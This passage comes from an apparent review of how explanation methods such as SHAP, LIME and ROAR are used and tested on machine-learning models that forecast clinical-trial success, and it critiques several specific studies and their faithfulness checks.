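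Kavalci and Hartshorn ran one ablation, to test accuracy, in which they trained a model for all phases with and without the phrase features and disease categories. Based on their reported counts, the model classified 68.0% of test trials correctly with these features and 66.1% without them. With almost 34,000 test trials, the difference is statistically significant but small. Yet phrases account for seven of the ten contributions named in the paper's examples. Both results could be right, because the phrases may repeat information in other inputs, and SHAP divides credit among overlapping inputs. But a clinician who saw a list dominated by phrases could easily overestimate how much the forecast depends on the wording of the criteria.

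The model's inputs may also include information recorded after a trial began. Kavalci and Hartshorn used the registry as it stood in July 2022, after the trials had ended, and sponsors can update their entries while a trial is running. A trial that stopped before it opened abroad might list few countries because it failed. This would be leakage, and SHAP values could faithfully show that the model relied on the number of countries without revealing the leakage.

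### Highlighted words

*Language Interaction Network for Clinical Trial Approval Estimation* (Gao, Fu and Sun, 2024) applied SHAP to a deep network called LINT. LINT works mainly from text, so it can cover biologics (drugs such as antibodies and vaccines) that lack the simple molecular structure HINT requires. Its inputs are the trial's summary, its eligibility criteria, descriptions of the drugs, and short phrases stating facts such as the type of sponsor. BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical papers, converts each piece of text into 768 numbers. A further network weights and combines the pieces, and LINT adds a vector for the disease codes before making its forecast.

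Gao and colleagues used 23,519 trials with outcome labels from the HINT project. They trained LINT on trials that finished before 2015 and tested it on the rest. Its ROC-AUCs in phases 1, 2 and 3 were 0.723, 0.702 and 0.770 for biologics, and 0.643, 0.654 and 0.740 for small-molecule drugs. The paper's abstract gives 0.770, 0.740 and 0.748 as the results for biologics in the three phases, but in the results table these are the phase 3 results for biologics, small molecules and the two combined. The abstract therefore overstates how well LINT predicts phase 1 and 2 trials of biologics.

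Gao and colleagues explained forecasts by using the SHAP package to hide words and measure how the output changed. The package replaces each hidden word with a placeholder from BioBERT's training, since models of this type are trained to fill in hidden words. That training usually hides only about 15% of a text at a time, whereas SHAP also tests versions with most of the words hidden.

The result is a Shapley value for each word. Gao and colleagues looked at plots of these values and concluded that the model "generally does rely on informative portions of text". They decided which portions were informative by reading them, so this too is a judgement about plausibility. Their case studies cover only two randomly chosen trials, too few to establish what the model generally does. The disease codes reach the forecast by a separate path, so if they stayed in place while SHAP hid the words, the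 plots would also leave out their influence.

One of the two trials shows how hard it can be to tell what an attribution explains. It tested botulinum toxin for urinary incontinence in people with spinal injuries or multiple sclerosis. The dataset labels it a failure because it had too few participants, although Gao and colleagues found that all its p-values were well below 0.05. LINT gave it a score of 0.38 out of 1. The paper describes this as an incorrect prediction of success, but a score of 0.38 would normally mean a prediction of failure, which would match the label. The highlighted words could therefore be evidence of why LINT was wrong or why it was right. If the score did reflect something that made the trial likely to fail, that may have been related to recruitment rather than to whether the drug worked.

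### When LINT lost the trial summary

Gao and colleagues also removed one kind of text at a time and measured LINT's performance without it. They present this ablation separately from the Shapley plots and don't compare the two.

| Text removed | ROC-AUC | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.679 | 0.726 | 0.647 |
| Trial summary | 0.613 | 0.000 | 0.386 |
| Trial facts written as text | 0.684 | 0.632 | 0.616 |
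| Eligibility criteria | 0.683 | 0.660 | 0.625 |
| Drug descriptions | 0.685 | 0.635 | 0.618 |

Without the summary, LINT had an F1 score of zero, meaning it did not correctly identify a single successful trial. Its accuracy of 0.386 suggests that it predicted failure for almost every trial. About 38.9% of the trials in the combined test sets failed, so a model that always predicted failure would have an accuracy of about 0.389.

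But the ROC-AUC fell much less, from 0.679 to 0.613. Since 0.5 is chance, LINT kept roughly 60% of its ability to rank trials. F1 can fall further than ROC-AUC because it depends on a cut-off, while ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model gives two successful trials 0.8 and 0.7 and a failed trial 0.6. If removing some text lowers the scores to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, their order and the ROC-AUC stay the same. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the model now predicts that all three will fail, so its F1 is zero.

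The paper doesn't specify whether Gao and colleagues retrained LINT after removing each kind of text. If they didn't, its scores may have dropped simply because the descriptions lacked a part that had always been there in training. If they did, a collapse this complete would be surprising, because training lets a model adjust its scores to the inputs it has. The other rows also suggest that they didn't retrain it. Removing the criteria, the drug descriptions or the trial facts slightly raised the ROC-AUC but reduced F1 by 0.07 to 0.09, as we'd expect if the scores had shifted without much change in their order.

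LINT's design suggests how this could happen. The published formula multiplies each text's vector by its weight and adds up the results, but shows no step that makes the weights add up to 1. Without such a step, removing a heavily weighted text would leave a smaller total for the final layers. The summary is also one item in a list that may contain dozens of criteria, so it could have acquired an unusually large weight.

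Gao and colleagues take the collapse as a sign that LINT relies mainly on the summary. LINT's output does depend heavily on having a summary, but the F1 score exaggerates how much information the summary supplies. The 0.066 drop in ROC-AUC is a better guide, although some of that drop may also come from the unfamiliar input.

A model may use an input even if removing it barely changes the results. LINT ranks trials just as well without the eligibility criteria, but other inputs may carry the same information, as in the histology example. The criteria can still have nonzero Shapley values, because these also include the criteria's effect when the summary's words are hidden. Highlighted words in the criteria would therefore be consistent with the ablation.

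Gao and colleagues could easily have checked the plots against the ablation. They could have added up the absolute Shapley values in each kind of text, over several hundred trials, to see whether the summary had by far the largest total. If it didn't, that would have been a reason to doubt the plots, the ablation or both.

LINT's drug descriptions come from DrugBank, an online reference work, and include the conditions each drug treats. An entry written after a trial ended could reveal that the drug was later approved. Such leakage probably didn't inflate LINT's ROC-AUC, since the model ranks trials just as well without the descriptions. A plot that highlighted them would still be somewhat suspect.

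### Explaining a copy of the model

*Clinical Trial Outcome Prediction using a Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts Approach* (Mota, 2025) is a student project with a group part that describes the model, MMCTO, and an individual part in which Mota explains it. MMCTO builds on an earlier design called LIFTED. A language model first turns trial data into ordinary sentences. MMCTO then encodes these sentences and the molecules, and passes each input to two of four small networks called experts. Its ROC-AUCs for the three phases were 0.69, 0.59 and 0.56 on the HINT data, and 0.78, 0.63 and 0.73 on a newer dataset, CTOD.

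Mota trained gradient-boosted trees to reproduce the predictions of MMCTO, a deep network, from four inputs: the trial's phase, condition, drug and enrolment. Mota then used SHAP to explain this second model, not MMCTO itself. The two models agreed on 87% of 3,080 test trials, but this figure doesn't measure how often either model was right about a trial.

A copy can give the same answers as the original model for different reasons. Mota's copy has no access to the eligibility criteria, the molecular structures or the summaries that a language model wrote. The group found that leaving out those summaries reduced MMCTO's phase 1 ROC-AUC from 0.69 to 0.63 on the HINT data, which suggests that the deep network was using them. SHAP could not attribute any importance to the summaries because they were not among the copy's inputs. Any effect they had on MMCTO's predictions would be attributed to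 the copy's four inputs or lost in the 13% of cases where the two models disagreed.

Enrolment and phase ranked as the most influential features, but the group's other results make the finding about enrolment hard to interpret. When they used enrolment alone to predict outcomes, the ROC-AUC was 0.50 (chance level) in every phase of the HINT data and about 0.2 in phases 1 and 2 of the CTOD data. A score so far below chance means that enrolment contained a strong signal, but the model predicted in the wrong direction. The signal may have come from leakage. ClinicalTrials.gov replaces the planned enrolment with the actual number when a trial ends, and trials that stop early usually have fewer patients than planned. If the project used final figures, enrolment would partly reveal the outcome.

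Mota acknowledges that the word "healthy" looked extremely influential only because of a data preparation error that there was no time to fix. Most features also seemed to have both positive and negative effects, which Mota found hard to interpret. Part of this difficulty may come from how Mota reads the plot, with negative values leading to an incorrect classification, positive values leading to a correct one, and colour showing the size of the impact. In a standard SHAP plot, a dot's position shows whether a feature lowered or raised the model's output, regardless of the true answer, and its colour shows whether the feature's value was low or high. Read that way, the plot could have shown whether large enrolments raised or lowered the copy's score.

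Mota nevertheless concludes that SHAP helps assure investors that the model follows clinical and business logic. The evidence doesn't support this, because nobody tested whether the copy uses its inputs the way MMCTO does.

### Confidence and intermediate risks

Two further studies make claims about interpretability without attributing a forecast to its inputs. In one, Chen and colleagues let HINT abstain when its confidence is low. Confidence is the larger of the predicted probabilities of success and failure, so a forecast of 0.2 has a confidence of 0.8. They use a separate set of trials to find a confidence threshold above which the error rate should stay below a chosen limit, allowing for sampling error.

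With this threshold, the ROC-AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.72 in phase 1, from 0.62 to 0.73 in phase 2, and from 0.68 to 0.77 in phase 3. But HINT made predictions for only 79%, 54% and 71% of the trials, respectively, so the higher figures come from an easier set of cases.

The phase 1 figures are also hard to reconcile. HINT's accuracy was 54.9% on all trials and 68.9% on the 79% where it did not abstain. If both figures come from the same model and the same trials, HINT's forecasts must have been wrong for roughly 97% of the trials where it abstained, far more than if it had been guessing. The same calculation for phases 2 and 3 gives an accuracy of 48% to 49% where it abstained, which is what we would expect from guessing.

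These results also cast doubt on how well HINT predicts trial success. Chen and colleagues used pretrained models from HINT's repository, and their ROC-AUCs without abstention were well below those in the 2021 preprint. Mota's group got even lower values, 0.55, 0.53 and 0.56, on its version of the HINT data. The data splits differ, so the comparison isn't exact. But if a model ranks trials little better than chance, an explanation of it mostly describes patterns that don't predict trial success.

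Chen and colleagues illustrate their method with a failed 4,822-patient trial of the heart drug Entresto. The model gave the trial a 0.287 chance of success, so it correctly rated failure more likely than success in this one case, whose result was already known. The example doesn't show which input produced the low score. The later journal version, *Uncertainty Quantification and Interpretability for Clinical Trial Approval Prediction*, includes a case study that demonstrated the model's improved interpretability, according to a machine-generated summary on the website of JoVE, a scientific video publisher. The summary doesn't mention an attribution method or a test of faithfulness.

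Halimi, Piffo and colleagues (2026), in *A Latent Risk–Aware Machine Learning Approach for Predicting Operational Success*, offer intermediate predictions as a form of explanation. They use data on 13,700 trials from TrialsBank, a private database owned by Sorintellis, the company that was the study's main funder. They define operational success as completing a trial as planned, with adequate recruitment and retention. A first set of models uses 182 features to predict four risks: poor recruitment, patients dropping out, departures from the protocol, and serious adverse events. A second model then predicts success from those risk predictions and the original features.

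The best version of the second model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate effects of its inputs that users can inspect. Halimi and colleagues don't publish any of these effects. They report F1 scores of 0.93, 0.92 and 0.91 for the three phases but no ROC-AUC. In phase 3, roughly four in five trials appear to have succeeded, so a rule that always predicted success would have an F1 score of about 0.9. A more informative measure is the share of failures the model correctly predicted, which was 69% in phase 2 and 54% in phase 3 on trials held back for a final test.

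Halimi and colleagues argue that the four risks make the forecast easier to interpret and point to things a trial designer can change. A user might well find it helpful to know that a trial is likely to recruit too slowly. But the second model also takes all 182 original features as input, so its forecast could depend mostly on those and very little on the predicted risks. Recruitment and retention are also part of the definition of success, so the explanation partly restates the outcome.

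In the study, the success forecast was right in 92% of 109 phase 2 trials where all four risk predictions were right, and in 67% of 45 trials where all four were wrong. Large errors in predicting recruitment or dropout went with less accurate forecasts, but errors in predicting protocol departures had almost no association with accuracy. For serious adverse events, the forecast was slightly more accurate when the risk prediction was wrong (87%) than when it was right (82%).

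This is closer to a test of the explanation than anything in the other studies, but it still measures accuracy. Some trials are probably hard to predict in every respect, which would produce the same pattern even if the second model did not use the risks. A direct test would change one predicted risk, hold everything else fixed and measure how much the forecast changed.

Optimising a model that already used three of the predicted risks raised its recall of failures in phase 2 from 0.33 to 0.71, and adding the fourth risk raised it to 0.72. The abstract also credits the predicted risks with making the model better at detecting failures, but the study has no comparison with a model that uses none of them. Halimi and colleagues are more cautious about giving advice on trial design, which they expect will require causal modelling.

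### The missing faithfulness test

No trial-success study seems to have measured how faithful its explanations are, though one may have been overlooked. No technical obstacle prevents such a test. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted* (2026) reports tests of this kind on a related medical task, in which a model reads a patient description and decides whether the case is an emergency. The study uses 100 cases to compare five methods of attributing a decision to individual words. One test removes the words with the highest attributions and measures how far the predicted probability falls. Another measures the fall when only those words are kept. If the attributions are faithful, the probability should fall a lot in the first test and only a little in the second.

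Gao and colleagues could have run both tests on LINT, but the results would have needed careful interpretation. In the emergency task, keeping only the top words raised the predicted probability above its full-text value, by 0.124 for the best-scoring method. The study takes this as confirmation that the other sentences were reducing the model's certainty. That may be so, but a few isolated words are also an unfamiliar input, and the model's response to them might reveal little about how it processes a normal description.

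The choice of scale also matters. Across four models, a variant of SHAP that works in log-odds did significantly better than standard Kernel SHAP when the researchers used log-odds to measure the effect of removing words, but they found no significant difference when they used probabilities. A probability near 0 or 1 may hardly change even when the log-odds change a lot.

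## Why one prediction can receive several attributions

To test whether an attribution is faithful, one first has to choose which attribution to test. A single prediction can have several, and they can disagree about which input mattered most, or even about whether an input raised or lowered the score. One reason they disagree is that inputs are statistically dependent, so the inputs that are present often contain clues about the value of an absent one.

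### Two inputs that always match

Suppose a model predicts that a trial's chance of success is (40 + 30S)%, where S is 1 if the trial has a large sponsor and 0 otherwise. The model also receives M, which is 1 if the trial has many sites and 0 otherwise, but does not use it. In the data, S and M are always equal, and both are 1 in half of the trials.

The average output is 55. A trial with a large sponsor and many sites scores 70, so its attributions have to account for the 15-point difference. There are two common ways to fill in an absent input. Marginal Shapley values, sometimes called interventional, draw on all the background data, regardless of the inputs that are present. Conditional Shapley values, sometimes called observational, draw only on cases that match the inputs that are present.

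| Inputs present | Average output, marginal | Average output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 55 |
| S = 1 | 70 | 70 |
| M = 1 | 55 | 70 |
| S = 1 and M = 1 | 70 | 70 |

The methods differ only in the third row. With M present and S absent, the marginal method draws S from all trials, half of which have a small sponsor, and gets 55. The conditional method draws S only from trials with many sites. These all have large sponsors, so it gets 70.

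We then average each input's contribution over the two possible orders of the inputs. Under the marginal method, S adds 15 points whether it comes first or second, and M adds nothing, so S receives +15 and M receives 0. Under the conditional method, whichever input comes first adds all 15 points, so each receives +7.5.

The conditional method therefore assigns credit to an input that the model never uses. The marginal method avoids this, but it must run the model on trials that never occur, such as one with a large sponsor and few sites. That does no harm here because the model ignores M. But suppose a second model matches the first everywhere except that it outputs 10 for a large sponsor with few sites. The two models give the same output for every trial that occurs, but the marginal values for the second model are 0 for the sponsor and +15 for the sites. The conditional values are still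 +7.5 each because they depend only on the outputs for trials that occur.

### True to the model or to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values. These are hard to compute, so Kernel SHAP assumes that the inputs are independent and uses marginal values as an approximation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that the marginal values are the right quantity, and that estimating the conditional values more accurately makes SHAP worse.

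They distinguish a property of the real object from the number we feed into the program. We can change the number without changing the object, and the output depends only on the number. We should therefore measure an input's effect on the output by setting that input and leaving the others with their usual distribution, which gives the marginal value. This requires no knowledge of what causes what in the real world.

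The example above is rescaled from one by Janzing and colleagues. They explain that the null player axiom, which gives zero to an input that never changes the output, applies to the table of averages and not to the model itself. In the conditional column, adding M to the empty set raises the average from 55 to 70, so M is not a null player there, and the example only seems to break the axiom.

They also ran experiments on linear models, where they defined an input's true contribution as its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average. Marginal values came closer to this than conditional ones, but they were bound to, because that product is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model.

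In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply that the right choice depends on the purpose. They support marginal values with the example of a lender's model that predicts who will default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them, one by one, to the average. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking gave credit to features that the model hardly used.

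Their case for conditional values uses gene-expression data from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they gave some of the credit to genes the model had left out. However, marginal values did about as well when they used a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

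Conditional values can also reveal that a model has reconstructed a feature it was not given. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and the conditional method gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input. This might be useful to an auditor who suspects that a model relies on a proxy for a forbidden feature.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values a "catch-22". Marginal values depend on how the model behaves on cases unlike any in its training data, and that behaviour may have little to do with what it learned. Conditional values require the analyst to model how the inputs depend on one another, and they change when the analyst includes a redundant input.

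For example, suppose inputs A and B raise a score by 12 points together but have no effect separately. Each receives an attribution of 6 points. If the analyst adds an exact copy of B, A's conditional value rises to 8, while B and its copy receive 2 each. A now appears four times as important as B, although the model's outputs have not changed.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are a poor general measure of importance. Other researchers add causal knowledge to the calculation. For example, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third kind of value that includes an input's effects through other inputs. This could help choose between some attributions that otherwise seem equally justified, but the result may be wrong if the assumed causes are wrong.

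The argument for marginal values seems stronger for judging faithfulness, because an input that a model ignores cannot be a reason for its prediction. But the second toy model shows that marginal values can mislead a reader who cares only about real trials. Treating correlated inputs as a single input is a partial remedy. In both toy models, sponsor and sites would then jointly receive +15 under either method. The reader would no longer learn which of the two the model used, although the data could not have shown whether which one it used mattered.

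### Which trials to compare with

The choice of background data can change an attribution even when the inputs are independent. Suppose a model gives higher scores to larger trials, and we want to explain its score for a trial with 300 patients. Enrolment correctly receives a positive attribution if the background data are phase 2 trials averaging 100 patients, and a negative one if they are phase 3 trials averaging 900.

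Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison in which integrated gradients gave most inputs attributions of opposite sign when the baseline changed from zeros to averages. They don't consider this a failure of the method, because each attribution explains the prediction relative to a different baseline. They think it is wrong to report an attribution without its baseline or to present it as the only correct one.

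According to *RelShap* (2026), drawing the background from the training data rather than the full dataset makes a negligible difference if the two have similar distributions. A trial-success study is more likely to have a problem if its background has a different mix of phases, diseases or failure rates from the trials a sponsor is planning. People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, so a sponsor should be careful with an attribution from someone with a stake in the forecast.

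### Running the same method twice

Two people can use the same model, method and source of background data and still get different attributions, because most software uses a random sample of that data. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this variation by explaining each prediction five times, usually with a fresh sample of 100 background cases, and comparing all ten pairs of runs.

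Two runs produced different top features 5.9% of the time for a neural network that predicted diabetes, and 42.9% of the time for the same type of network trained on a large consumer-credit dataset. The credit model had only ten inputs, and the researchers ran every combination of present and absent inputs, so the differences between its runs probably came from the choice of background cases.

In the credit data, the attributions barely changed, but several features had nearly equal attributions, so small changes were enough to reorder them. Rankings can therefore exaggerate the instability. A user who saw the attributions with their ranges would realise that the top features were nearly tied, but software often presents a ranked list, and many users look at little else.

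Explanations could be unstable even when the network's confidence was high. One network gave a loan applicant a 94% chance of being a bad credit risk, but no two of the five runs agreed on the three most important features. This case was unusual. The typical applicant in that dataset had three features that ranked near the top in at least four of the five runs.

Attributions varied less between runs when the background sample was larger. On the consumer-credit data, the top three features differed between runs 49% of the time with 100 background cases and 19% with 1,600. Summarising the background as clusters, a common shortcut, also made runs agree more closely, but often on top features that differed from those computed with the full background. For a decision tree, the top three differed in 89% of comparisons, versus 6% with random samples.

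The test closest to a detailed trial-success model used a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 inputs. Two runs gave different top features 34% to 38% of the time, and different top three features around 80% of the time. Kernel SHAP samples input combinations, which added a second source of noise in this test. LINT's text has far more words than this dataset has inputs, and the LINT paper does not report repeated runs.

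*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found a more reassuring result when it replaced exact numbers with coarse bands, such as ages with age groups. With three bands, SHAP typically moved about 5% of the total attribution, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking, but the top features stayed the same. With five or more bands, LIME's attributions shifted no more than they did between repeated runs on the same data, so comparing two single runs would not have distinguished the effect from noise.

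### Equally accurate models

Retraining a model can also change an attribution. A "Rashomon set" is the set of all models that perform about equally well on a task. These models often produce conflicting attributions, according to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025). Each attribution could be perfectly faithful to its own model.

The sponsor-and-sites example contains such a set. The formulas 40 + 30S, 40 + 30M and 40 + 15S + 15M give identical outputs for every trial that occurs, but their marginal values credit the sponsor alone, the sites alone and both equally, respectively. The random starting weights alone could determine which formula a training run arrives at.

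This is more of a concern when accuracy is modest. Many different rules perform about equally well when much of the outcome is noise. If the inputs predicted the outcome almost perfectly, a model that ignored the important ones would usually do worse, and developers would reject it. *VAR* (2025) cites theoretical work that links noisy data to larger Rashomon sets. This link probably applies to trial-success models, whose inputs also overlap heavily. For example, one model might recognise a cancer trial by its disease code and another by the phrase "histologically confirmed".

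The LINT ablation suggests that a model that never sees the eligibility criteria can rank trials as well as one that does. A faithful attribution would give the criteria no weight in the model that never sees them, but might give them a large share in the other. A sponsor who learns that an exclusion rule lowered the score should therefore ask whether a retrained model would produce the same attribution.

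Hwang and colleagues compared the effects of retraining the model and drawing new background cases. Retraining generally mattered more on their two small datasets (392 and 988 cases), and the background mattered more on the two with about 45,000. The published HINT dataset falls between these sizes, so developers would need to check both effects. More data may help, since *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which explanations from equally good models became more consistent as the training set grew.

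*Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that three lung-cancer imaging networks made almost identical predictions, with correlations of at least 0.99, but the correlations between their LIME explanations were only 0.22 to 0.25. Some of the disagreement between explanations may come from LIME's random sampling. Comparing repeated LIME runs on one network would show how much.

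Input rankings agree far better across other clinical models. *Information rather than architecture* compares ten types of model that predict precancerous changes of the cervix. It divided each model's ROC-AUC above chance among five groups of inputs, and the groups ranked in the same order for all ten types, with the clinician's assessment first. In *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning*, a study of thyroid nodules, three types of model had the same six top predictors, and the correlations between their full rankings ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

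These two results are good evidence that different models can rely on the same inputs across many patients. They support explanations of single forecasts less, because averaging over patients removes much of the variation, and grouping overlapping inputs removes differences in how credit is split among them. A developer of a trial-success model might get similarly stable results by reporting averages for the drug, the disease and the criteria, but those averages would not show a sponsor which sentence lowered one protocol's score.

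### When methods disagree

Users often try several attribution methods on the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. The interviewees cared mainly about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

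The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Four compare the top few features on two lists by counting how many features the lists share, how many of those have the same rank, how many have the same sign, and how many have both the same rank and sign. The other two compare the order of a chosen set of features, one with a rank correlation and the other by counting the pairs that appear in the same order on both lists.

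The researchers applied these measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods, using data on criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and images. For a neural network that classified defendants using seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on some cases, meaning that the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders. Sampling noise is an unlikely cause, because the Shapley values were exact for this dataset and the researchers used enough samples for the other methods' results to stabilize.

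Disagreement was worse for text. Among the top 11 words in a news item, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. But LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on images divided into large regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Methods may agree more when there are fewer, larger inputs.

Some of these conflicts are between correct attributions. Suppose a linear model adds half a point for each trial site, and it scores a trial with 10 sites when the average is 12. The gradient is +0.5, since one more site would add half a point. Gradient × Input, which multiplies the gradient by the input's value, gives +5. The marginal Shapley value is −1, because the trial has two fewer sites than average. All three describe the model correctly, but a user who expects a single measure of importance will see a contradiction.

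This also helps explain which methods agreed in the results. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the case. Gradient × Input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs agreed poorly. For a linear model, both methods in the first pair return the coefficient, and both in the second return the coefficient times the input if the baseline is zero.

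Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time it was shown and Gradient × Input 7%. Their reasons included a method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with their intuition (32%) and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%), none of which involves checking the explanation against the model.

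The paper reports that 86% of responses described either a personal rule of thumb or no way to resolve disagreements. That is 12 of only 14 people, all of whom had met the problem in their own work. The other two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

More recent results for medical text look similar. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) applied five attribution methods to a language model that sorts medical abstracts by topic. On average, SHAP and LIME both selected 31% of the words that either one selected. The overlap was 19% between SHAP and a method that combines attention with gradients. Agreement was higher when the model was more confident. Another method could easily have highlighted different words for LINT.

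*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Users would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness. For example, LIME and Kernel SHAP can be misleading in the same way because both rely on unrealistic altered inputs.

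## Testing whether an attribution matches the model

Nobody can look up the correct attribution for a deep network, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. They remove the inputs that a method rates highly and watch the output, scramble the network to see whether the explanation changes, or build a case in which they already know what the model must be using. Most of the results below come from image classifiers and date from 2018 to 2022, so they are more useful for judging the tests than for deciding which method a drug developer should use today.

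### Removing the highest-rated inputs

In a deletion test, researchers remove the inputs of one case in order of attribution, highest first, and record the model's output after each step. If the attribution is faithful, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with an empty case and adds the inputs in the same order, and the output should rise quickly if the attribution is faithful. The word-removal tests on emergency cases, described above, are shorter versions of the deletion test.

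The result depends on how researchers change the inputs. Suppose a model's score rises by 2 points for each standard deviation of extra sites and by 1 point for each standard deviation of extra enrolment. We want to explain its score for a trial with an average number of sites and an enrolment three standard deviations above average. If we reset each input to its average in turn, enrolment matters more, because resetting it lowers the score by 3 points and resetting the sites changes nothing. If we instead raise each input by a tenth of a standard deviation, the sites matter more, because the score rises by 0.2 points rather than 0.1. The marginal Shapley values are 0 for the sites and 3 for enrolment, so SHAP would pass the first test and fail the second. The gradient is 2 for the sites and 1 for enrolment, so it would fail the first test and pass the second.

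*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) attributes conflicts between tests partly to differences in what an explanation is meant to show about the model and which comparisons are relevant to that. If a sponsor wants to know why a trial scored above average, the relevant comparison is to reset inputs to their averages. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) identifies at least three settings that researchers have to choose in such a test, and warns that people can manipulate the results by changing them. Fixing the settings before running the test would reduce that risk.

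Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that deletion tests can also go wrong when either of two inputs is enough to produce the same score. Suppose a model gives a high score to any trial that has a large sponsor or many sites, and our trial has both. Removing either input alone leaves the score unchanged, so the test marks that input as useless.

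The best-known problem is that a case with missing parts looks unlike anything the model saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and it classified 76.68% of test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, and the first network had failed largely because it had never seen such images.

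The same effect should appear in trial data, though its size may differ. An unfamiliar input is also a likely reason LINT's F1 score fell sharply without the trial summary.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues tested attribution methods with a procedure called Remove and Retrain (ROAR). They used each method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trained five new networks from scratch on each altered dataset. The further accuracy falls, the better the method is at finding informative pixels.

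On three image datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than choosing pixels at random. (Guided Backprop is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network.) SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both are versions of SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions for noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar failure on a dataset of small images, where accuracy did not fall until the researchers had removed the 70% of pixels that Deep SHAP or integrated gradients rated highest.

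The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is a different model, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier example, the model uses only the sponsor, although the number of sites always matches the sponsor, so a faithful attribution would give the sponsor all the credit. But if we remove the sponsor and retrain, the new model will learn the same pattern from the number of sites. Its accuracy won't fall, so the test will count against the attribution. Zhou and colleagues make the same objection. Hooker and colleagues reply that accuracy will drop once the test has removed every copy of the information. That drop would show that the sponsor and the number of sites matter together, but not which of them the original model used.

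In their own demonstration of ROAR, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 inputs. All 16 contained the same strong source of noise, and four also contained a weak signal about the label. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that had no signal. Accuracy fell early without retraining, as if those 12 inputs were important, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues take the second result as the right answer.

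Retraining gives the right answer about which inputs contain a signal, but the original model almost certainly used the other 12 too. A linear model can estimate the noise from them and subtract it from the four informative inputs, which is why the best-fitting formula gives them nonzero weights. Deleting them breaks this correction, but a retrained model can find another way to make it with the remaining inputs. The simple deletion test was therefore closer to the truth about what the original model computed in this case.

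ROAR can also give an attribution a better score for losing information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before running the test. Blurring can't add information about the network, because the filter doesn't use the network. Yet one common filter improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because the test then removes solid patches, which a new network can't easily reconstruct from their surroundings. On a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71% when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% when a random rectangle covering half the image was removed, although neither choice depended on the network.

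This casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels, so part of their advantage may come from the shape of the removed regions.

Table columns have no neighbours, so the blurring problem should not arise in a tabular trial-success model. It could arise in text, where losing a whole sentence usually does more damage than losing the same number of scattered words. The poor results for integrated gradients concern individual pixels in photographs, so they don't transfer to trial data. The problem of duplicate information does, and it may well be worse there because many inputs can identify a cancer trial.

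### Scrambling the model

If an explanation stays the same after a network loses what it learned, it can't be describing what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compares the attributions at each stage with the originals. The second trains a new network on the same data with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network has learned nothing about how images relate to their true labels, so its attributions should differ from those of one trained on the true labels.

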